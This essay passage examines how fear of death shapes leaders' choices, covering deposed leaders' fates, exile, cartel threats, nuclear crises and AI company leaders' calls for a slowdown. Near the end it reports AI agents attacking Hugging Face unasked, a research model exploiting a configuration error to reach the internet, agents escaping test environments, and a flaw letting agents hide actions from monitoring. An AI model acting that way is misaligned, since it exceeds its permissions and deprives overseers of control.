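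### What happens to leaders who lose power

In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) studied 2,130 leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003. About 8% of those who left office in a regular way, for example by retiring or losing an election, suffered exile, jail or death within a year. Among those who lost power irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations, the figure was 80%.

Death accounts for less than a quarter of that 80%. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, give separate figures for each fate in a larger data set covering 188 countries from 1875 to 2004.

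| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Exile | Prison | Violent death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 5% | 2% | 3 (0.2%) |
| Irregular removal by domestic opponents | 567 | 43% | 18% | 114 (20%) |
| Removal by a foreign state | 72 | 54% | 22% | 1 (1%) |

A leader who retires or loses an election has about a 1 in 630 chance of dying violently within a year, compared with 1 in 5 for one whom domestic opponents force out. These figures exclude later deaths, such as that of Saddam Hussein, whom Iraq executed more than three years after the American invasion removed him.

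The 1 in 5 figure also mixes retaliation with punishment after office, because an assassination is an irregular way of losing power. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones (a different Jones from the one who studied AI risk) and Benjamin Olken, counts 298 reported attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59, or 20%, killed the leader. The true success rate is probably lower, since governments can hide a failed plot more easily than a leader's death. If all 59 are among the 114 deaths in the table, about 55 of the remaining 508 leaders, or 11%, were killed by their opponents after losing power.

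The leaders in the larger data set held office for about four years on average, or roughly 12,600 years in total. There was one assassination for every 210 years in office, and one violent death of any kind for every 107. A national leader's yearly risk of violent death has therefore been close to the 1% used for the selfish senator, and about a hundred times the rough estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a modern minister's risk from the government's own policies. The risk has varied widely between countries. Of the eight Haitian presidents who fell between December 1908 and July 1915, four went into exile, one went to prison and three died violently.

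Only the part of this risk that depends on a leader's decisions can influence those decisions. If a land reform would double her yearly risk of assassination from 1 in 210 to 2 in 210, the added risk is equivalent to losing about $48,000 a year, valuing her life at $10 million. If her risk would be the same whatever she did, it gives her no reason to prefer one policy to another. Goemans and colleagues decline to judge assassins' motives, so their data don't show how many of the assassinated leaders could have survived by deciding differently.

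Jones and Olken compared countries whose leaders died in an assassination attempt with countries whose leaders survived one. Survival is largely a matter of luck, so the comparison is almost as good as an experiment. Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy if the leader died than if he survived. But this measures the effect of replacing a ruler, and is weak evidence about how fear affects one. The autocrats who survived also knew that somebody had tried to kill them, and on average their countries changed less.

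### Why a losing leader may fight on

Suppose a president is losing a border war. If he makes peace now, he will have to give up a province, and there is an 80% chance that his officers will overthrow and kill him. If he fights on and loses the whole war, the chance is also 80%. If he wins, it is 5%. His army has a 10% chance of winning, and another year of fighting would kill 20,000 soldiers.

Suppose a leader faces an 80% risk of death if he makes peace. If he fights on, he has a 90% chance of losing and facing the same 80% risk, and a 10% chance of winning and facing a 5% risk. His overall risk is then 72.5%, so he is 7.5 percentage points safer if he continues a war that he will almost certainly lose. Choosing a long shot because an ordinary failure would probably be ruinous anyway is called gambling for resurrection.

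Let S be his chance of being killed after a small defeat, L his chance after a large one and W his chance after a victory. If he cares only about staying alive, he fights on whenever his chance of winning is greater than

(L − S) / (L − W)

With L at 80% and W at 5%, the results are as follows.

| His risk of death after a small defeat (S) | Chance of winning needed for him to fight on |
|---|---|
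| 80% | Any chance at all |
| 65% | More than 20% |
| 20% | More than 80% |
| 5% | He always makes peace |

Harsher punishment makes the president more willing to stop only if it falls mainly on the large defeat. If S is 65% and his officers would certainly kill him after a large defeat, he needs a 37% chance of winning to keep fighting, instead of 20%. If they would certainly kill him after a small defeat too, he still chooses badly despite the threat to his life. He fights on at any odds because making peace early does nothing to protect him.

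The same penalties could have deterred him from starting the war. If he had a 2% chance of a violent death in peacetime and an even chance of winning, starting the war would have raised his risk to 42.5%. But if his officers were already plotting against him and his peacetime risk was 50%, starting the war would have made him safer.

### Does this happen in real wars?

Goemans concludes from his earlier work that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing, because they expected severe punishment for defeat. In his later data, leaders who lost a war or an international crisis were indeed more likely to lose office irregularly, but no more likely to lose it in a regular way. Leaders who had started a conflict were less likely than leaders at peace to be removed irregularly, while those whose countries were attacked were no less likely.

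His main example of a leader protecting himself through war is Idi Amin of Uganda. By 1978 the economy was collapsing and part of the army had mutinied. Amin sent troops into Tanzania after the fleeing mutineers, and Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers whom their own side seemed to have executed. A war can let a ruler get rid of the people most likely to overthrow him.

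Researchers have long suspected that leaders start wars to save themselves, but have struggled to show it. The political scientist Patrick James complained in 1987 that "seldom has so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice". Goemans thinks earlier studies failed because they treated every way of losing office as equally bad. A prime minister who expects to lose an election can expect a comfortable retirement and has little reason to gamble on a war. This is a good explanation for the mixed results, but his statistics cannot establish what leaders intended. Rulers who are already sure of their generals' loyalty may be more willing to send them abroad, so those who start wars may have been safer to begin with.

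Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, model how a leader's fate affects bargaining between countries. In their model, a leader is more willing to make concessions for peace when the result of a conflict has less effect on his hold on power, and when losing power has milder consequences. If giving up a province would get him killed, the other side may be unable to offer enough to compensate him. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get into wars.

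Debs and Goemans also use leaders' personal safety to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. A president who can lose a war and still retire safely is freer to make peace. Kant instead credited the citizens' say in war, and Jackson and Morelli credited leaders' smaller political bias. Democracies differ from dictatorships in all three ways, so all three explanations fit the pattern. Anyone who wanted to reduce war by threatening leaders would need to know which is right.

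### Exile and prosecution

A losing ruler who can retire safely abroad has a low S. Amin was losing his war in 1979 when Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels marched on his capital. He fled to Libya and then Saudi Arabia, where he lived comfortably until his death. He was never punished for his crimes, but Uganda was spared a last stand in the capital. Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines also went into exile in 1986 instead of fighting to the end.

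A ruler has less reason to trust a promise of safety at home, because his successors can break it once he has given up his army. In *The Price of Justice*, a draft paper, Krcmaric (2014) argues that exile solves this problem by putting the ruler beyond their reach, but that international prosecution has made exile less reliable. He dates the change to October 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. It was the first time a foreign country had arrested a former leader for international crimes. Other rulers then saw the risk in the case of Charles Taylor of Liberia, who gave up power in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Nigeria handed him over in 2006 under American pressure, and he is serving a 50-year sentence.

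Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that leaders who had presided over atrocities used to go into exile at virtually the same rate as other leaders, but are now about six times less likely to go. The draft used data from 1960 to 2010 and counted a leader as responsible for atrocities if his government had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained campaign. A statistical test that did not assume a date in advance found the biggest break in those leaders' rate of exile in 1997, the last full year before Pinochet's arrest.

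Exile is rare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Krcmaric's draft put it at about seven times, with a margin of error from about one and a half times to more than forty. The draft's evidence that wars have become longer is weaker. After 1998, civil conflicts ended at about half the usual rate when the leader was responsible for atrocities. Before 1998, he found no clear effect, but the estimate was in the same direction, and the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

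His favourite comparison is between two rulers who fell in the Arab Spring in 2011. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia had not used overwhelming force against protesters, and he fled when key supporters deserted him. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, for whom the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant, turned down offers of refuge and fought until rebels killed him. But Gaddafi may have been more stubborn, or have thought he could win. A more recent exception is Bashar al-Assad, whose government killed civilians on a vast scale, yet who fled to Russia when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024. Assad's choice still fits the theory reasonably well, because Russia is much harder to pressure than Nigeria was.

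New governments also have to decide how to treat the rulers they replace. Goemans and colleagues list 56 transitions to democracy between 1974 and 2004. Democracy later collapsed in 6 of the 16 cases where the former ruler went into exile or prison, and in 7 of the 39 where the former ruler escaped violence, exile and prison. This gives a new government only a weak reason to hesitate before taking revenge, because the numbers are small and countries that punish their old rulers may be less stable to begin with.

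### Does fear of punishment prevent wrongdoing?

Krcmaric's findings are about rulers who have already committed atrocities, but the case for punishment depends on its effect on rulers who haven't yet decided whether to commit them. If ordering a massacre will end a ruler's chance of a safe exile, he has a new reason not to order it. Krcmaric accepts this and says that deterring atrocities and prolonging wars may be "two sides of the same coin".

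Whether the threat deters a ruler from ordering a massacre depends on how much he thinks the massacre would help him keep power. Suppose that if he loses power, his risk of death is 20% with a safe exile and 65% without one. Ordering a massacre would rule out exile but cut his chance of losing power from 10% to 5%. It would raise his overall risk of death from 2% to 3.25%, so he holds back. But if protesters already have a 20% chance of toppling him, and a massacre would still cut that to 5%, it would lower his risk of death from 4% to 3.25%. The threat of punishment is therefore most likely to restrain rulers who are fairly secure, and least likely to restrain those who are close to falling.

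There is some evidence of deterrence, but it is hard to interpret. The political scientists Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink found in 2010 that, among countries moving to peace or democracy, those that prosecuted human rights abuses were less repressive than those that did not. But governments willing and able to hold such trials may be less repressive anyway, and the sample leaves out countries where a dictator was still in charge. Krcmaric concludes in *The Justice Dilemma* that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs civil wars. A reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) inferred that policymakers could expect longer but possibly less violent civil wars. The estimates of both effects are too rough to show whether this saves lives overall.

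The best evidence that an execution can improve other people's conduct comes from the Royal Navy. Britain executed Admiral John Byng in 1757 over the loss of Menorca to the French. In *Encouraging Others*, Voth and Xu found that officers with ties to Byng performed markedly better after his death. Using data from 963 courts martial, they found the same improvement among captains with ties to other convicted officers.

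This is weak evidence that rulers would govern better under threat of death. Voth and Xu attribute the improvement mainly to the loss of influential connections. Officers who could no longer rely on a powerful friend had to earn their promotions by fighting well. The navy also wanted its captains to do a simple thing, attack the enemy harder, and it could see whether they had. A good policy decision can still have a bad result. A court that punishes policymakers for bad results gives them a reason to avoid any decision that could visibly go wrong. Legal penalties for AI decisions have the same problem.

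### Bribes and threats

A drug cartel that threatens a mayor wants to punish him for doing his job, whereas courts at least try to punish wrongdoing. In *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead", 2006), Ernesto Dal Bó, Pedro Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella model a group that can influence an official with both bribes and threats.

Threats reduce the bribes a cartel has to pay, which makes corruption more common. To use invented numbers, suppose a mayor would need $100,000 to make up for the guilt and legal risk of ignoring a smuggling route. A cartel without gunmen has to pay him that much. If the cartel can threaten him with an extra 0.5% chance of death for refusing, and he values his life at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $50,000 to him, so he will cooperate for a bribe of $50,000. If the threat is a 1% chance of death, he will cooperate without a bribe.

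Threats also affect who goes into politics. They make the job less attractive both to honest people, who run a risk, and to dishonest people, who collect smaller bribes. Dal Bó and colleagues predict that able people, who have better alternatives, will stay out. The people who still want the job may be those with the most to gain from it or with no safe alternative. Goemans and colleagues suggest something similar about Haiti, where a politician who stayed out of power was also in danger from whoever held it, and the presidency offered a chance to become very rich.

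Counts of murdered officials miss the places where intimidation works best, because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out. If nobody has attacked a town's mayor for ten years, the town may be peaceful, or its mayors may have been obeying a cartel.

Mexico has suffered many such murders. In *High-Profile Criminal Violence* (2021), Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley studied cartel attacks on hundreds of local officials and candidates between 2007 and 2012. The attacks were more common around local elections and in places where local politicians could not count on the federal government to protect them because their political rivals ran it. Trejo and Ley conclude that the cartels wanted control over local government, so they attacked when and where it was easiest to get. Mexico has nearly 2,500 municipalities, so if criminals murder five mayors in a year, a mayor's average risk is about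 1 in 500, which is equivalent to losing $20,000. A mayor who openly opposes a cartel runs a much greater risk, while one who cooperates may run less, although a rival cartel may then want him dead.

Killing a politician can also prompt the state to act against the killers. Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan in Michoacán, spent months demanding tougher action against organised crime before an attacker killed him on 1 November 2025. His widow succeeded him, and the federal government sent thousands more troops to the state. If cartels expect this response, they have a reason to prefer quiet threats and bribes to murder. Mayors elsewhere may still think more about Manzo's death than about the troops.

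### Threats to American legislators

Threats change a legislator's vote more effectively than a danger she shares with the public. Someone who threatens to kill the selfish senator for voting yes will do so whether or not the measure passes, so she counts the full risk of murder. But she still multiplies the policy's own danger by π, the chance that her vote decides the outcome. If π is 1/1,000, a 1 in 1,000 risk of murder costs her $10,000, as much as a policy that would certainly kill her.

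The number of threats has grown quickly. The US Capitol Police investigated 3,939 threats and other worrying communications against members of Congress, their families and their staff in 2017, 9,474 in 2024 and 14,938 in 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and very few of these cases lead to an attack. No assassin has killed a sitting member of Congress since Leo Ryan died in Guyana in 1978, a span of more than 25,000 member-years. However, several members have survived serious attacks, and in June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a sitting member and former speaker of the Minnesota House of Representatives, and her husband.

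The best-known claim that threats changed votes comes from Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, in McKay Coppins's biography *Romney* (2023). Romney said that a Republican congressman wanted to impeach Donald Trump after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol but voted against it out of fear for his family. He also described a meeting at which a senator said he was leaning towards convicting Trump, and colleagues urged him to think of his safety and his children. The Senate fell ten votes short of a conviction, so this senator could not have changed the result alone, but he could have made himself a target. The model therefore predicts that such threats would work.

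Romney was reporting other people's reasons, and those people had a motive to make themselves look better. A Republican who voted to impeach Trump also risked losing his next primary, and fear for one's children is a more sympathetic excuse than fear for one's seat. Probably both mattered. Even if the threats changed only a few votes, they moved those votes towards whatever the angriest people wanted, so they could have improved the decision only by accident.

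### Maduro and Khamenei

Foreign attacks removed two rulers from power within two months in 2026. On 3 January, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. Of the 72 leaders whom foreign states removed between 1875 and 2004, 22% went to prison within a year, as Maduro did, and only one was killed.

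Maduro's last weeks in power resemble the cases Krcmaric studied. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Maduro had told Trump by phone that he would leave Venezuela if he and his family received a full legal amnesty, including an end to the case against him at the International Criminal Court. Trump reportedly turned down most of Maduro's requests. Maduro may never have meant to go, but his terms suggest that fear of prosecution made leaving harder. After his capture, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. She kept most of his government in place, cooperated with Washington on oil and released some political prisoners.

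Khamenei had been warned that he was a target. In June 2025, during an earlier war, Israel's defence minister said publicly that he could not be allowed to go on existing. Khamenei still refused to give up uranium enrichment, the main American demand. He was 86, and Jones's adjustment for age would put V at only $1.25 million for a man with five years to live. He may also have thought that conceding would bring down his government and that he would then die anyway.

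His death did not make Iran's leaders give in at once. They fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and other targets in the Gulf states, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In March the clerics responsible for the succession chose his son Mojtaba, and the war continued until a ceasefire in early April. By then Iran had suffered more than five weeks of bombing, so nobody can tell how much the new leaders accepted the ceasefire out of fear for their own lives and how much because of the damage to the country.

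Older research gives reasons to expect this response. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape argued that killing leaders from the air rarely changes a government's policy, partly because their successors often want the same things. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if the target believes he will be safe once he complies. The strikes on Iran came while its government was still holding nuclear talks with the United States, which cannot have made any promise of safety more believable. Rodríguez may have cooperated because she had better reason to think cooperating would keep her in office. But Venezuela and Iran differ in too many other ways for two cases to settle the question.

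The effect on rulers elsewhere will take years to appear, and some of it may never become public. Krcmaric assumes that leaders learn from what happens to one another, and cites research on Kim Jong Il of North Korea. After seeing hostile rulers without nuclear weapons fall, Kim concluded that he should never give up his own. Keeping them may well have made him safer, but it did so by increasing the danger to everyone else.

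## Do leaders act on a danger that would kill everyone?

A leader who fears assassination can hire more guards, but guards are no help against human extinction. The hope that leaders will prevent a shared catastrophe to save themselves depends on four things being true of a leader:

- She wants to go on living.
- She believes that the danger is real.
- She believes that her own decision affects it.
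- Restraint would cost her less than the danger does.

A leader who badly wants to live longer can have a selfish reason to pursue a technology that might kill everyone, if she thinks it would also cure her.

### Would officials care if they understood?

On the forum LessWrong in 2024, Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that governments would ignore the risk of extinction from AI, because nearly all the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders had left office. He expected them to treat it as they treat public debt and climate change. Seth Herd replied that very few people in government understood the danger, so nobody had yet seen how officials would respond to it. He wrote that officials may be selfish, but some of them care about themselves, their children and their grandchildren, and learning about the risk in detail could completely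 change their attitude.

Tabarrok's argument works for a leader who thinks only about votes. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a president who ignores foreigners ignores about 96% of the deaths, and voters cannot punish her for a disaster that comes after she retires. But if she fears for her own life, she has a reason to prevent the disaster even if she ignores foreigners and expects to be out of office by then, since an AI that killed everybody in 2032 would kill former presidents too. Debt and climate change are poor comparisons because they are unlikely to kill the officials who neglect them.

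Tabarrok's better example is nuclear technology. Governments strictly regulated its civilian uses while racing each other to build weapons that endangered everyone, including the people who ordered them.

He also quotes an exchange that shows how hard it can be to make officials aware of a danger. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Herd could fairly answer that the senator had heard one sentence and not the argument behind it, although that sentence was a very plain warning.

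Another commenter objected that companies look no further ahead than the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that they take better account of the future than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer doesn't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of his farm. This argument is reasonable for ordinary long-term costs, but it fails for extinction. An investor who dies with everyone else loses everything whichever shares he owns, so he has no financial reason to pay less for shares in a company that might cause extinction.

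### Kennedy, Khrushchev and Reagan

Nuclear war is the best historical test of the hopeful argument, because leaders on both sides of the Cold War believed the danger was real and had great influence over it.

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that only lunatics or suicides would start a nuclear war. "We, however, want to live," he added. Two days later he agreed to remove his missiles from Cuba. The American editor Norman Cousins, who interviewed him soon after the crisis, reported that Khrushchev said he had of course been scared, and had feared for his own country and all the others a nuclear war would devastate.

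Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If Kennedy was right, he was in far greater danger than the selfish senator with her 1% risk. According to *Thirteen Days*, his brother Robert's memoir of the crisis, the thought of children dying, in America and all over the world, disturbed him most.

This is good evidence that leaders dreaded nuclear war, but little of it concerns their own deaths. Khrushchev talked about countries and Kennedy about children. A nuclear war would probably have killed both men along with the people they were worried about, so we can't tell from their caution how much they valued their own lives.

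Kennedy and Khrushchev also had ordinary reasons to settle. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and could not have won a conventional fight in the Caribbean. Khrushchev got a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba in return for removing the missiles, and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Kennedy's recordings show that he told his advisers on 27 October that most people would think such a trade fair. He doubted he could justify a war to keep missiles he had been willing to give up anyway.

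Khrushchev presumably wanted to live just as much in the spring of 1962, when he decided to send missiles to Cuba, as he did during the crisis that October. He hoped to install them before the Americans noticed. His fear of death restrained him only once he could see the danger, and by then escaping it depended partly on luck and on Kennedy.

On the night of 26 October, Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, wrote to Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. The hopeful argument predicts that a leader in such danger would act differently. In the film *The Fog of War* (2003), Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said Castro told him thirty years later that he had expected Cuba to be totally destroyed. Castro may have thought that he would die in an invasion whatever he did. If so, a nuclear war added little to his own risk but much more to everyone else's.

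The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 left American and Soviet leaders badly frightened and more careful about later crises. In 1963 their governments set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they kept building the weapons that made crises so dangerous, and the Soviet arsenal grew more than tenfold by the mid-1980s.

On 10 October 1983, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". That autumn he also found a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war sobering. In November he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone should tell them the United States did not intend one. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably friendlier speech about the Soviet Union.

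In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Reagan's fear of an accidental war caused this change. She points out that Mikhail Gorbachev cannot have caused it, because he took power more than a year later. But a presidential directive of January 1983 had already listed negotiation among the aims of American policy. Reagan also believed that his military build-up had put him in a better position to negotiate, and he faced an election in November 1984. In his diary entry about the film, he concluded that America needed a deterrent as well as a way to make sure that nuclear war never happened. The 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles also needed Gorbachev's agreement.

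The film and the briefing made Reagan think about nuclear war, much as having a draft-age son may have made congressmen think about the draft, but they didn't change his own chance of dying in one. Reagan had also nearly died when he was shot in 1981, and he suggested in his memoirs that this might have made him feel he should use the years he had left to reduce the nuclear threat. That sounds more like duty than fear for his own safety.

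All these examples come from crises that ended peacefully, so they may overstate how reliably fear restrains leaders. If fear had failed to restrain a leader in 1962 or 1983, the resulting nuclear war might have left few people or records to document it.

### What AI company leaders say and do

Leaders of AI companies have expressed more belief in a shared catastrophe than most officials have. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that could include disasters that most people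 would survive.

All four men kept building AI anyway. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and founded xAI the same year. When xAI launched a new model in July 2025, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. A person who feels this way might accept a lot of danger out of curiosity.

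In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could make it improve faster than people could learn to control it. His other reason was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

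He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not want to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

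Altman agreed, and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* lists Hassabis as a supporter and reports that Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would do little to stop agents from breaking out during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

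Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their work. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its closed test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement cited in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that an earlier review by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups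 had not verified this.

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one. According to a Reuters comparison cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted.

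These delays are short for people who fear a catastrophe, but longer than a company with no interest in safety would accept. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests that Anthropic is reluctant to wait longer because it would lose ground to its rivals if it waited alone. Amodei seems willing to accept a much longer delay if the law makes his competitors wait too.

Self-preservation is only one possible reason for the delays. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that slow everyone down. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting such rules to hold back newer rivals, and added that the companies faced enormous legal liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.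 Restraint is also not always expensive. According to Parekh, Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-run cost.

These motives favor delay just as fear of death does, so a few weeks' delay can't show which of them mattered. A better test would be a long delay that made a company lose its lead, brought it no legal or commercial benefit, and didn't apply to any of its rivals, but no leading company has yet accepted such a delay.

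### Disbelief and rivalry

President Trump gave two reasons for refusing to slow AI down. One was that the danger isn't real. He called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that robots were not going to take over the world, The Straits Times reports. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also said "negative forces" were making claims about things that won't happen. The other was competition with China. He wrote, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and warned that guardrails could make America lose its lead.

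The two reasons are very different beliefs, but they can lead to the same policy. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary sees nothing to gain from restraint, while one who takes it completely seriously may still press on if she thinks somebody else will build the technology anyway.

Suppose a president believes that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. She also believes there is a 90% chance that a rival will build it if her country holds back. Stopping would lower her risk of death only from 10% to 9%. If she thinks the rival is careless and its AI would have a 12% chance of killing everyone, stopping would raise her risk to 10.8%. With those beliefs, she would race to build it even if she cared only about staying alive.

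She would, however, be very interested in an agreement that both sides could check. If it cut the chance of the rival going ahead from 90% to 30%, her risk would fall to 3% or 4%, depending on how careless the rival was. A leader who doesn't believe in the danger would value the agreement only as a way to slow the other side. Eagerly seeking a verified agreement is therefore a sign that a leader is worried about a rival rather than dismissive of the danger.

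By this test Trump's position is mixed. In September 2026 his government agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Neither step fits well with the view that the whole danger is a hoax. But both required little sacrifice from him, and he has not proposed any limit on how fast the two countries develop AI. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* reports that Vice President JD Vance was more cautious, saying that Americans shouldn't be afraid of AI but that its risks needed thought. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering". That gives some support to American leaders who expect China to press on, and Chinese leaders can conclude the same about the United States from Trump's remarks.

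Sacks argued that if the companies' unreleased models were frightening enough to justify a slowdown, the companies should slow down and stop pretending to need anyone's permission. This is fair to the extent that each company controls the danger from its own models, and OpenAI's pause shows that a company can stop when it wants to. But a company that stops alone leaves the risk from its rivals in place. If three companies each had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 11.5%, and one company stopping alone would lower it only to about 8%.

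Amodei himself relies on the rivalry argument. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

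In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked which of these reasons mattered. He thinks America's lead over China is large enough to make the first worry manageable. He asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everybody joined. If Amodei said yes, his objection would be mainly about rivals, and a treaty could address it. Mowshowitz suspects the answer is no. He also complained that Amodei did not explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

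The second complaint is more serious. Someone who builds AI would find it comfortable to believe that careful people can make it safe. On Caplan's theory, Amodei has good reason to check that belief, since a mistake could kill him, and he may well have done so. But the air minister who died in the crash of the airship R101 also had a strong selfish reason to find out whether it was safe before he boarded.

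Some legislators reject both of Trump's reasons. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Their support is some evidence for Herd's view that officials can come to take the danger seriously, though it doesn't show they are afraid for themselves. They have also sacrificed very little for the bill so far, since it is far from passing.

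### When wanting to live favours speed

Amodei's first essay mentions his own mortality as a reason for urgency. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay will kill people whom AI would have saved, and a leader who is old or ill could be one of them.

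In the comments under Tabarrok's essay, Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, debated how much a pause would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worth it. About 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the pandemic, so Barnett argued that, for people now alive, a one-year pause is worth it only if it cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. Kokotajlo thought that a pause right around the time when AI matched human abilities would easily do this, cutting the risk by at least ten points. Barnett was less sure. He put the whole risk at not much more than 10%, so a cut that large would have to remove nearly all of it, and he doubted that the extra time would help as much as people claimed.

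A leader who cares only about herself would use her own risk of dying and not the world's. Let m be her chance of dying of something else during the year, r the chance that AI kills everyone if it arrives now, and s the same chance after a year's delay. If AI arrives now, she lives to enjoy its cures with probability 1 − r. If she waits, she must survive both the year and the AI. Waiting is better for her when

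(1 − m) × (1 − s) > 1 − r

This assumes that a successful AI would save her at once, and that the year of waiting is worth very little compared with the long life that would follow. For an American man of 80, m is about 6%. In recent years, American politicians died at 0.56 times the usual rate. If that held at 80, m would be about 3.4%. Amodei and Altman are in their early forties, when a man's yearly risk of death is around 0.3%.

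| Who decides | Chance of dying in a year | A 10% AI risk must fall below | A 5% AI risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his early forties | 0.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Average person in the world | 0.7% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
| American politician aged 80 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary American man aged 80 | 6% | 4.3% | Even zero is too high |

If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a year's delay would make it perfectly safe, a selfish man of 80 with an ordinary life expectancy would still want it now, because he would have a 95% chance of surviving if it came at once and a 94% chance if he waited. But a 5% risk to about 8.2 billion people means 410 million expected deaths, while roughly 60 million people would die during a year's delay. He would cause about 350 million extra expected deaths to improve his own chance of survival by one percentage point.

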